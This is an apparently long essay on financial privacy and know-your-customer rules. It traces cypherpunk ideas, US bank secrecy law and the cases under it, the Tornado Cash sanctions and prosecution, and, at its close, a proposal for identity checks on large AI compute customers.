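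The parties to a contract put up deposits in case they default. In Dai's example, one party promises to solve a problem and deposits 1,000 units, the other promises to pay 100 units for the solution and deposits 200, and an arbitrator deposits 500. The ledger sets aside all 1,700 units until the contract ends. If the three still can't agree on the outcome, each member of the community looks at the evidence, decides who owes what, and updates their own ledger. Dai did not explain what would happen if honest members decided differently and their ledgers no longer matched.

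He called this version impractical because it needed a broadcast channel that nobody could jam and that reached everyone at once. In the second version, a smaller group of servers keeps the ledger. The servers put down deposits they can lose for misconduct and regularly publish their records so members can check them.

B-money was less private than ecash in one respect, because whoever kept the ledger could follow every payment made with a given key. But it had no bank, so there was no obvious firm a government could order to identify customers. The paper that introduced Bitcoin later cited b-money, as the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* notes.

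Dai's claim that violence would become impossible holds only for people who keep their pseudonyms completely separate from the rest of their lives. The extortionist in May's example already knows the victim's name and address, so a ledger of pseudonyms would not protect that person.

### David Brin and other critics

May wrote that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and others had asked him why governments wouldn't ban such encryption, and that some people objected to his even discussing the subject, in case it provoked a ban. He replied that personal computers were already too widespread for a ban to work in anything short of a police state.

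The science fiction writer David Brin thought the cypherpunks had chosen the wrong defence, and he debated Finney and others on the Extropian mailing list in December 1996. In *Re: Brin on Privacy*, Brin (1996) argued that ordinary people would lose much of their privacy whatever they did, because the rich and powerful would always have better tools for watching and hiding. He thought encryption would let everyone hide, but that the people with the most to hide would have the best tools for it. He wanted to make sure that the powerful were watched too. He regarded accountability as the basis of freedom, and privacy as one of freedom's benefits.

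Brin challenged the cypherpunks to name a case in which secrecy had made ordinary people freer. The secret ballot is an obvious one, since it stopped landlords and employers from punishing people for their votes. His argument was stronger for open-meetings and freedom of information laws, which had forced governments to reveal things they wanted to keep secret.

The economist Robin Hanson defended Brin's prediction but asked why citizens could choose to put cameras in police stations but not to keep cameras off themselves. Brin said he didn't understand the question. Another list member replied, in *brin on privacy*, that nobody had a way to put mutual transparency into practice, and that the government still had warehouses of secret papers from the First World War. When someone else asked how he would stop powerful people from using encryption, Brin said he hoped exposure and shame would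 make secrecy unfashionable, but admitted he didn't have all the answers. He also thought it wise to allow anonymous whistle-blowing, although anonymity is difficult to protect in a world without secrets.

Finney objected that Brin's ideas threatened his freedom to use encryption. Two years later, Finney (1998) raised a more interesting worry on another mailing list. If surveillance made every law fully enforceable, he wrote, laws that people routinely ignore would become frightening, and majorities could force everyone to live by conventional morality. He could still see the appeal of a world in which the people who made the laws had to obey them.

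In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) later accepted cameras on police and officials but rejected mass surveillance of everyone else. Know-your-customer rules would have satisfied neither Brin nor Finney, because the bank and the state learn about the customer, who learns nothing about them in return.

### Early writers on AI risk on the same lists

Several people who wrote early about the dangers of advanced AI took part in these discussions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler as prominent Extropians, alongside Finney and Dai, and finds that the group was already having much of the modern debate about AI in 1996. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists Dai's posts to the cypherpunk list from 1994, to the Extropian list from 1997, and to LessWrong, where he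 discussed AI risk, from 2009. His home page lists both b-money and his work on AI safety. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* shows that the issue of Extropy with Finney's article also had one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. These links don't show that these people agreed about money-laundering law. They disagreed about much else, and one Extropian, Lee Daniel Crocker (1997), called the cypherpunks "a bit juvenile and paranoid". In the debate with Brin, Yudkowsky (1996) wanted complete privacy for citizens, legal cryptography and round-the-clock video of officials, but he did not mention banks.

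## How banks came to identify their customers

When the cypherpunks first met in 1992, American banks had been reporting large cash transactions to the government for twenty years. They had no strict duty to identify every new customer until 2003, four years after a public campaign defeated a more ambitious version of the requirement.

### The Bank Secrecy Act and the $10,000 report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly because Americans were using secret foreign accounts to evade tax and hide criminal profits. The Act let the Treasury require banks to keep records, such as copies of cheques, and to report large cash transactions. The Treasury set the threshold for these reports at $10,000 in 1972 and has never raised it. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, puts the equivalent in 2023 at about $72,880. The Cato Institute, a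 libertarian think tank that wants to abolish the reports, adjusts for inflation from 1970 instead and gets about $86,000.

A cash report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who brings in or takes out the money, and identifies anyone they are acting for. Since 1987 banks have had to add up a customer's cash transactions in a day, so four deposits of $3,000 count as one of $12,000.

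The early rules on opening an account were much looser. According to the Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003), the rule that replaced them, a bank had 30 days to get a new depositor's taxpayer number. If it failed, it could keep the account open as long as it put the customer on a list that the Treasury could ask to see.

### The Supreme Court on bank records

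The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police usually need a warrant to search someone's papers at home. Bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the Bank Secrecy Act violated the amendment. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. The majority held that a bank's record-keeping was not a search, because the government still needed a subpoena or other legal process to see the records. It also rejected the banks' objections to the cash reports, but did not rule on the depositors' objections because none had claimed to make cash transactions large enough to report.

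Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that extending the reporting duty significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions, because payments can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. Inflation has since cut the reporting threshold's real value to about a seventh of what it was when the Treasury set it.

Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court considered whether a customer could object when the government obtained his records from a bank. Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia. They sent subpoenas to his two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques and deposit slips without telling him. The Court held by seven votes to two that he could not object, because the papers were the banks' business records and by dealing with a bank he had taken the risk that it would pass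 on his information. This became known as the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

Together, the two rulings left depositors little chance to object. Justice Thurgood Marshall had predicted this in his 1974 dissent, complaining that the Court would call a depositor's claim premature until it was too late. The word "voluntarily" is hard to defend, because the Act required banks to keep many of these records whether or not the customer agreed. Congress restored some protection in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act. Federal agencies seeking someone's bank records must now usually notify that person, who can object in court. The 1978 law has many exceptions, and it does not cover the reports that banks are required to file.

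*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set the first major limit on the third-party doctrine. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI had obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone, covering 127 days, under a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that the FBI had needed a warrant. It reasoned that the records gave a nearly complete account of his movements and that he had not really chosen to share them, since a phone produces them whenever it is on and few people can manage without one.

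Much of this also applies to a bank account, which is hard to live without and whose card payments show where the customer was. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that financial records reveal even more than location records. But the majority expressly left *Miller* in place. A customer also makes each payment deliberately, with the bank's help, whereas a phone transmits its location without its owner doing anything. The case for protecting the name and address a customer gives when opening an account is even weaker, because they reveal much less than a list of payments.

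### Money laundering becomes a crime

Before 1986, disguising the source of criminal money was not itself a federal crime. Prosecutors had to rely on related offences, such as tax evasion or failure to file a cash report. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made it a crime to use the proceeds of certain offences in a transaction intended to conceal their source or promote further crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It also outlawed structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to keep each one under the reporting threshold.

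Banks file cash reports based only on the size of a transaction, but they have to use judgement to recognise laundering. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require banks to file suspicious activity reports. The Cato Institute considers this perhaps the most consequential change to the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank can hardly judge what is suspicious for a particular customer unless it knows something about them.

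In 1989 the G7 group of large economies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which soon published forty recommendations on money laundering. Under these, banks should identify customers from official documents and should not keep anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously false names. The recommendations are not legally binding, but members inspect one another's laws, and from 2000 the FATF published lists of countries it considered uncooperative. Banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, which gives governments a strong reason to comply.

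### The "Know Your Customer" proposal of 1998

In December 1998 four US bank regulators proposed to turn all this into a general duty. They openly called it "Know Your Customer". In the version that the Federal Reserve (1998) published, every bank was to have a written programme by April 2000 for doing five things:

1. Establish who each customer was.
2. Find out where the customer's money came from.
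3. Work out which transactions the customer would normally make.
4. Monitor the account for transactions that did not fit.
5. Decide whether those transactions were suspicious and, if so, report them.

"Customer" included the people behind an account as well as the one who opened it. If a small offshore fund opened an account, for example, the bank had to know the fund's shareholders. A business might have to name its own suppliers and customers so that the bank could check what it had said about itself. If a prospective customer refused to answer, the bank was to turn them away.

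The regulators expected little change for most people. A customer whose only income was a directly deposited salary would be easy to understand, and the bank could group such customers together and review only transactions above a set limit. Private banking customers, who are wealthy and move large sums, would get much closer attention, and a bank might have to review nearly all their transactions. The Federal Reserve also didn't want banks to send questionnaires to all existing customers, since banks could learn most of what they needed from past transactions.

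The Federal Reserve argued that many banks already followed these procedures but had trouble persuading customers to answer questions that a competitor would not ask, and that a rule for all banks would solve this problem. It also warned that a banker who avoided asking about a customer's money for fear of embarrassment could be prosecuted for money laundering if the money turned out to be criminal. It mentioned privacy mainly to say that some customers might see the procedures as an unnecessary intrusion.

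Opponents began to organise before the regulators formally published the proposal. In November 1998 the digital cash advocate Robert Hettinga forwarded an article about the plan to the cypherpunk mailing list (Hettinga, 1998). His message included a call for a grassroots uproar from a campaigner named McDonald, whose group had already fought national identity cards and medical ID numbers. This shows that list members knew about the proposal, but it is little evidence of what most of them thought. The Libertarian Party then ran a website that made it easy to e-mail a protest to the regulators, the American Civil Liberties Union joined in, and the Texas congressman Ron Paul introduced legislation to stop the rule.

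The FDIC, one of the four regulators, received 254,394 comments. Of these, 105 supported the proposal, according to the FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). The Federal Reserve received over 17,000 more, which also overwhelmingly opposed the proposal.

Most of the people who wrote to the FDIC were private citizens who saw the rule as an invasion of privacy. Some also thought it would not stop money laundering and that customers would pay for it. Every bank and banking group that commented also opposed the rule, even though the regulators wanted to protect the industry's reputation. They complained about the cost, especially for small banks, and feared losing customers to financial firms that the rule did not cover. They also said they needed their staff to prepare computers for the year 2000. The number of comments measures how well a campaign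 is organised more than what the whole public thinks, but the regulators could point to few supporters.

On 8 March 1999, the day comments closed, the FDIC's chairwoman, Donna Tanoue, said she would urge her board to drop the proposed rule. She told the Associated Press, "The public has spoken very loudly and clearly" (*FDIC Chief Yields On New Rules*, 1999). The four regulators announced the withdrawal together on 23 March. The OCC, which regulates national banks, cited privacy and the likely burden in its notice, *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999). Banks still had to file cash reports and suspicious activity reports.

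### Section 326 and the 2003 rule

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Section 326 directed the Treasury and the financial regulators to write rules requiring financial institutions to verify the identity of anyone opening an account, keep records of how they did so, and check the name against government lists of terrorists.

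The regulators published a draft in July 2002. This time they received about 500 comments, mostly from banks and their trade associations. Of the few individuals who wrote in, some objected to giving a bank their social security number, while others hoped the checks would reduce identity theft. Most banks accepted the general approach but argued over details, and they got much of what they wanted. For example, the Treasury Department dropped a requirement to verify everyone authorised to sign on an account, which would have included junior employees of corporate customers and extra users of a credit card. Banks had to comply by October 2003.

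| | December 1998 proposal | 2003 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | The bank chooses its methods, with photo identification where practical | The bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, then verifies the customer's identity |
| Who counts as the customer | The account holder and the people behind the account | The person or company that opens the account |
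| Source of the customer's money | The bank must find out | No requirement |
| Normal transactions | The bank must predict them and watch for exceptions | No requirement |
| Existing customers | The bank relies mainly on account data, with full checks for risky customers | Exempt if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are |
| Copies of identity documents | The bank keeps them if the law allows | No requirement |
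| Terrorist lists | No requirement | The bank must check any list issued for this purpose |

The 2003 rule was stricter about the four pieces of information every customer had to provide, but it required banks to learn far less about how people earned and spent their money. That probably explains part of why it was received differently. The attacks explain another part, and Congress had also settled that regulators had the authority to act.

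The checks would not have kept the September 11 hijackers out of the banking system. The commission that investigated the attacks found that the hijackers had opened accounts in their own names, using passports and other documents. Those accounts helped the FBI reconstruct the plot afterwards. The Treasury had not issued any terrorist list under section 326 when it published the rule.

Congress and the Treasury later adopted most of the 1998 proposal in separate measures. Another section of the PATRIOT Act required banks to ask wealthy foreign private banking clients where their money came from. The Treasury's 2016 Customer Due Diligence Rule required banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies, understand the purpose of each customer relationship and monitor accounts continuously. By the 2018 compliance deadline, banks were doing nearly everything that a quarter of a million people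 had written to the FDIC to prevent. The main exception was that banks had no general duty to find out where every customer's money came from.

### Evidence on whether the rules work

Nobody can count the crimes that identity checks prevent, so researchers have looked at how much criminal money the authorities recover. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime published the best-known estimate in 2011. The office combined existing studies of drug sales and other crimes, and concluded that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009. The authorities seized or froze less than 1% of this, probably about 0.2%.

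EU member states told Europol, the EU's police agency, that between 2010 and 2014 they froze about €2.4 billion of criminal proceeds a year and finally confiscated about €1.2 billion. Europol compared these amounts with an estimate of €110 billion a year for all criminal proceeds in the EU, and found that 2.2% was frozen and 1.1% confiscated. The amounts recovered are fairly reliable, but estimates of total criminal income are little better than educated guesses. Even if Europol's total were three times too high, the authorities would have confiscated only about 3% of criminal proceeds.

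These figures show that most criminals keep their money, but not how much AML rules help, because police also find money by other means and any crimes that the rules deter produce no money to seize.

Estimates of the cost of compliance vary by source. The Cato Institute (2026) cites about $59 billion a year for US financial institutions. That number comes from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and benefits if the problem looks large. In 2020 the GAO examined eleven banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act had cost them 0.4% to 2.4% of their operating expenses in 2018. The smaller banks generally paid a larger share.

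Banks and other firms filed 27.5 million reports in 2024, by Cato's count, most of them cash reports. The GAO measured how many cash reports law enforcement opens, using the access logs of the central database and of five agencies that keep their own copies. Law enforcement used the central database to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. In 2023 alone, counting the agencies' own systems too, it opened less than 3% of the reports from that decade. If the $10,000 threshold had kept up with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports.

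Critics usually judge suspicious activity reports by how many investigations start with one. Cato found that the reports had led to only 370 criminal investigations at the IRS, the US tax authority. In testimony to Congress on Cato's behalf, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Anthony (2026) gave a figure of 275 and looked at why banks file. Terrorism accounted for 0.013% of reports and human trafficking for 0.04%. The most common reasons were that the bank didn't know where the money came from or that a cash transaction was just below the reporting threshold.

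Banks have good reason to file too many reports. A regulator can fine a bank for failing to file a report, but filing a pointless one takes only some staff time. For similar reasons, a bank may close the account of a customer who is expensive to check, even without evidence of wrongdoing, which the industry calls de-risking. A 2018 GAO study of banks near the Mexican border estimated that about 80% of them had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Some of those customers may well have been laundering money, but that is harder to say of the US charities working abroad that the Charity & Security Network surveyed in 2017. Two-thirds of them reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers, and some had lost accounts.

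### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the rules say these counts miss most of the benefit. If a case began with an informant's tip, an investigator may still use a report to find a second suspect or a hidden account, but the case would not be among Cato's 370. IRS investigators have reported that most of the people they recommended for prosecution in recent years had a related report on file. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because banks file so many reports that anyone who handles a lot of cash will probably have one. The GAO's count also left out intelligence agencies, and many of the police agencies it surveyed in 2020 considered cash reports an important source of information.

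An archive can be useful even if few of its records are ever opened, because nobody knows in advance which customers will matter. This argument defends identity records better than it defends reports, because identity records stay at the bank until an investigator asks for them, while reports go to the government whether or not anyone has asked.

The rules may also deter people. The cash report puts criminals to the trouble and expense of structuring deposits to stay under $10,000, though it may only make them more careful. In *Chasing Dirty Money* (2004), the economists Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman suggested testing the rules by looking at the price launderers charge, which should rise if the rules make laundering harder. Reliable prices are hard to get, and neither side has used them to settle the argument.

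The evidence against mass reporting is fairly strong, since a much higher threshold would remove most cash reports and few people in law enforcement would notice. There is much less evidence on identity checks, and none of these studies compares similar banks with and without such checks.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The FATF had long criticised the United States for letting people set up companies without revealing who owned them. Congress responded by passing the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered tens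 of millions of companies.

Two federal courts in Texas soon blocked the rule nationwide, and it came back into force only on 18 February 2025. Twelve days later the Treasury announced that it would not penalise US citizens or companies that ignored the rule. FinCEN exempted them in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also promised to delete the information US persons had already provided. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report, and only about their foreign owners, so a foreign criminal can avoid the rule by setting up a company in Delaware.

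The courts had not forced this retreat. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Corporate Transparency Act did not, on its face, violate the Fourth Amendment, and a request for Supreme Court review was still pending in August.

Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them, but since February 2026 they no longer have to ask again every time an existing customer opens another account. In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a 2020 plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of some international transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Republican senators have also proposed raising the threshold for cash reports to $30,000, according to MLex's *US Senate Republicans propose raising Bank Secrecy Act reporting thresholds* (2025).

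The government is asking for more identity checks in other areas. In June 2026 the Treasury and the bank regulators proposed requiring companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, to identify their customers. The rule would cover only an issuer's direct customers, because the regulators thought it unfeasible to identify everyone who later holds a token (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*).

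The Trump administration has also begun to use bank identity rules for immigration enforcement. In 2003 the Treasury wrote its rule so that banks would not necessarily have to establish whether a customer was a US citizen. It let them accept an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which the IRS gives to people who can't get a social security number, and consumer groups praised the flexibility for immigrants. An executive order of May 2026 told regulators to look for signs that people without legal status were opening accounts or borrowing money. In June the Treasury made it easier for banks to share information about suspected customers, and an ITIN became a possible warning sign (Sweet 2026, *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was not asking banks "to become immigration officers",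 and the order did not require them to collect citizenship information, a requirement they had lobbied against for months.

This is close to what the cypherpunks had feared, that records collected for one purpose would be used for another. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed going further with the owners of companies that hold bank accounts. Banks could no longer accept an ITIN in place of a social security number for these owners, and the rule would confirm that banks may ask them about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) advised banks to proceed carefully, because Congress, the states or a later administration might investigate why they had asked and whether they had passed the answers to immigration authorities. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

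## Bitcoin exchanges and the Tornado Cash case

Some digital currencies that came after ecash still had a company that kept the accounts, and American prosecutors brought cases against two of the biggest.

The Florida cancer doctor Douglas Jackson and a partner launched e-gold in 1996. Customers owned fractions of gold bars in a vault and could transfer them to one another online. To open an account, they needed a working e-mail address and a name, which could be false. The company recorded every transfer, so it could trace stolen money between accounts but often couldn't identify who held them. In 2007 prosecutors charged e-gold with money laundering and with transmitting money without a licence. Its lawyers argued that a firm that handled no cash could not be a money transmitter, but the judge disagreed. The company and Jackson pleaded guilty in 2008, and Jackson received six months of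 home detention instead of prison.

Arthur Budovsky ran Liberty Reserve from Costa Rica, and it did even less to check customers' names. An undercover agent opened an account as "Joe Bogus" of "Completely Made Up City". Customers bought the currency from independent exchangers and never paid Liberty Reserve directly, so it had no bank records that might identify them. Prosecutors closed it in May 2013, alleging that it had laundered more than $6 billion, and in 2016 a judge sentenced Budovsky to 20 years in prison.

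Each company kept the only ledger of who owned what, so neither currency could outlast the company behind it.

### Bitcoin's public ledger

In January 2009 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin, which has no company behind it. As in Wei Dai's b-money, many computers each keep a copy of the ledger, and a user pays by signing a message with a private key, which moves coins from one address (the equivalent of an account number) to another. Computers compete to add the latest batch of payments by solving a puzzle, and the winner collects new coins. If two versions of the ledger conflict, everyone follows the one with more computing work behind it, which solves a problem Dai had left open. Users don't have to give a name, but anyone can read the ledger, which shows the amount and the addresses for every payment ever made. Bitcoin is therefore pseudonymous but traceable. As with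 the numbered loyalty card, linking one payment to a person exposes the other payments made from the same address.

The theft from the exchange Bitfinex shows that bitcoin can be traced years after it is stolen. In 2016 a hacker took about 120,000 bitcoin. Investigators followed the coins through thousands of transactions to accounts at other exchanges. A New York couple had opened some of these accounts in their real names. In February 2022 the Justice Department seized over 94,000 of the coins, by then worth $3.6 billion.

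### Identity checks at the exchanges

Most people get bitcoin by buying it, and many later want to sell it for ordinary money. They usually do both at an exchange, a business with a bank account, staff and customers. In March 2013, two months before the Liberty Reserve arrests, FinCEN issued guidance that treated exchanges as money transmitters. The exchanges had to register and take on AML duties much like those of banks. People who only used a virtual currency to buy things had no such duties.

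When FinCEN returned to the subject in 2019, it said that someone who accepts customers' coins and sends them on in a way that hides their origin is a money transmitter, but someone who only supplies software for doing this is not. This distinction became important later.

The same year, the FATF, the international body that sets AML standards, extended its "travel rule" from banks to crypto firms. If Alice sends bitcoin from her exchange to Bob's, her exchange must give his exchange her name, her account number and a further detail such as her address or date of birth, along with Bob's name and account number. The standard lets countries apply lighter requirements to transfers below $1,000. Since the end of 2024, the European Union (EU) has applied the rule to transfers of any size. A bitcoin payment has no space for a name, so the exchanges had to build separate systems to send these details.

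The rule works only if there is a firm at each end of the transfer. If Bob keeps his coins in his own wallet, meaning software or a small device that stores his keys, no firm receives Alice's details or checks Bob's. In 2020 FinCEN proposed that US firms record larger transfers to such wallets and report those above $10,000, but it never adopted the proposal.

Identity checks at exchanges also create a risk that bank customers don't face to the same degree. In 2025 Coinbase, the largest American exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its support staff abroad to copy the records of about 69,000 customers, including home addresses and pictures of identity documents. A thief who knows which ledger address belongs to which customer can also check at any time how much that customer has there.

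### How Tornado Cash hid the trail

People who want to hide their payments on a public ledger can use a mixer, which pools coins from many users and pays them out to new addresses. Early mixers were businesses, such as Bitcoin Fog, whose customers had to trust its operator, Roman Sterlingov, not to keep their coins or keep records of their transactions. Having an operator also meant that the police had someone to arrest. A jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports.

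Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others created Tornado Cash in 2019. It mixed users' funds using smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that moves money according to fixed instructions whenever a user triggers it.

Suppose Alice wants to hide where her 100 ether came from. She sends it to a pool that accepts only deposits of exactly 100. Her computer generates a secret and attaches a scrambled version of it to the deposit. Days later, she proves to the pool's contract that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which. The contract pays 100 ether to a new address and marks the secret as used, so she can't withdraw twice. Chaum's system also used fixed amounts and a list of spent coins, but it relied on a bank where Tornado Cash relies on a program.

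The secrecy depends on how many people use the pool, as Judge Don Willett (2024) explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. If Alice is the only user, anyone can see where her money went. With five users an onlooker has to guess, and with thousands the onlooker has almost no chance of guessing correctly.

Ethereum charges a fee for each transaction, and a new address has no ether to pay it. If Alice sent some from her old address, she would reconnect the two. Independent middlemen called relayers solved this by paying the fee and deducting it, plus their own charge, from the withdrawal. To join the official list, relayers had to deposit TORN, a token the developers had issued. Most relayers also paid a charge that went to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens to vote on the project.

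In 2020 the developers gave up control of the pools in a ceremony with over 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove the pools or block anyone from using them. Other parts of Tornado Cash, including the list of relayers, could still be changed.

### The sanctions of 2022 and the appeals court

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which normally names people, companies and ships. This made it illegal for Americans to use the mixer. In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the Treasury justified the decision by saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The $7 billion figure is too high, because it is about the total amount that had passed through the mixer. The blockchain analysis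 firm Elliptic traced roughly $1.5 billion of that to crime. That is still a large share, and North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes.

The sanctions could not stop the pools from operating. Honest Americans with money in them now needed a government licence to withdraw it, while the North Koreans could withdraw as before. A prankster soon sent small sums from Tornado Cash to the television host Jimmy Fallon and other celebrities, who could not refuse the payments even though receiving them was illegal.

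Six users sued, with financial backing from Coinbase, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone linked his crypto dealings to his home address. They lost in the district court, but in November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously ruled in their favour.

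The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasoned that property can be owned, that owners can normally keep others out, and that nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. The Treasury replied that its own regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with a program. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Willett also thought the pools were closer to a tool than a service, because services involve human effort.

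The argument is convincing for the pools but applies to little else. The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could be sanctioned, and Willett accepted that someone might own contracts that can still be changed. The users had also argued in the district court that the sanctions violated free speech, but they lost on that point and did not appeal it. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of exempting such software from sanctions and said that only Congress could fix this. Congress might do so by adding a new definition of property to the 1977 law.

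The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", as WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reports. The Treasury argued that the delisting gave the users everything they had asked for and left the court with nothing to decide. The users still wanted a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April, the district court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Semenov himself remained under sanctions.

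### The trial of Roman Storm

The appeals court had ruled on the program, but the government could still prosecute the people who made it. Storm, an American citizen, stood trial in New York in July 2025 on three conspiracy charges: money laundering, evading sanctions and running an illegal money transmitting business.

Prosecutors presented Tornado Cash as effectively a company. In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said that the founders had paid for its infrastructure, advertised it and cashed out more than $12 million. They had continued after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for a huge theft from Ronin, a network built for an online game. The founders then added a filter to their website to block sanctioned addresses, but prosecutors called it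 ineffective because a thief could first move the coins to a new address. The filter also did not affect the pools, which anyone could reach without the website.

The defence said that Storm had written software, had no control over anyone's money and could not have stopped the hackers. That was true of the pools, but he and his partners could have closed the website, which would have made the mixer harder for most users to operate.

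On 6 August the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the claim that Tornado Cash broke the law by failing to register with FinCEN. They argued only that Storm had knowingly helped to transmit criminal money, so the jury did not have to decide whether the makers of a mixer must find out who uses it.

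Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said the department would not approve new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose makers don't control users' assets. The department still asked to retry Storm on the two undecided charges, which together carry a maximum of 40 years in prison.

Storm has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. At a hearing in April 2026, she asked several times whether merely keeping Tornado Cash running or issuing updates was a crime, according to DL News, but warned against reading too much into her questions. His lawyers have also cited a Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not liable for customers who pirated music. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that in August Failla had still not ruled on his request and set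 the retrial for 26 April 2027. Storm complained that Chainalysis, which helped the government trace the money, had itself earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

A Dutch court treated Pertsev more harshly, sentencing him in May 2024 to five years and four months in prison for laundering about $1.2 billion. The judges held that Tornado Cash worked exactly as its makers had designed it, and that the makers were responsible for the result even if nobody could change the pools any more. Pertsev appealed.

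### Rules for firms and rules for software

From 10 July 2027 a new EU regulation will forbid banks and crypto firms to keep anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers obscure their transactions, including through privacy coins such as Monero, which hide the sender and the amount. The regulation is narrower than the ban on anonymous crypto that people often describe, because its preamble exempts suppliers of wallet hardware and software that have no access to their customers' coins. A Spaniard could still keep Monero in their own wallet, but would struggle to buy it from a licensed exchange.

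The United States has moved the other way. FinCEN (2026) announced on 5 October that it was withdrawing the 2020 proposal on self-held wallets and another that would have imposed special requirements on firms whose transactions involved mixers. Developers still do not have the legal protection they wanted. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Clarity Act, under which developers who never control users' money would not count as money transmitters, but the Senate failed to advance it in September 2026 (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026).

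A government can order an exchange to identify its customers and can close it if it refuses. No one could carry out such an order for the Tornado Cash pools. The government can still prosecute developers, which may discourage others but doesn't stop a program already running. It can also monitor the exchanges where people trade coins for ordinary money, though this is slow against a determined thief. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. Anyone could watch on the public ledger as they swapped most of it for bitcoin within weeks, largely through services that didn't require customers' names.

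A cloud provider can ask developers who rent computing power for their names and can cut off their service, much as an exchange can with its customers. Developers who train models on their own chips have no such provider, like people who use their own wallets, except that they first had to buy a lot of hardware from someone.

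## AI safety researchers propose identity checks for large cloud customers

In 2023 an American cloud company could rent out thousands of AI chips without verifying who was renting them. That October, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government make cloud companies identify any customer using enough compute to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. They based the proposal on the know-your-customer rules for banks.

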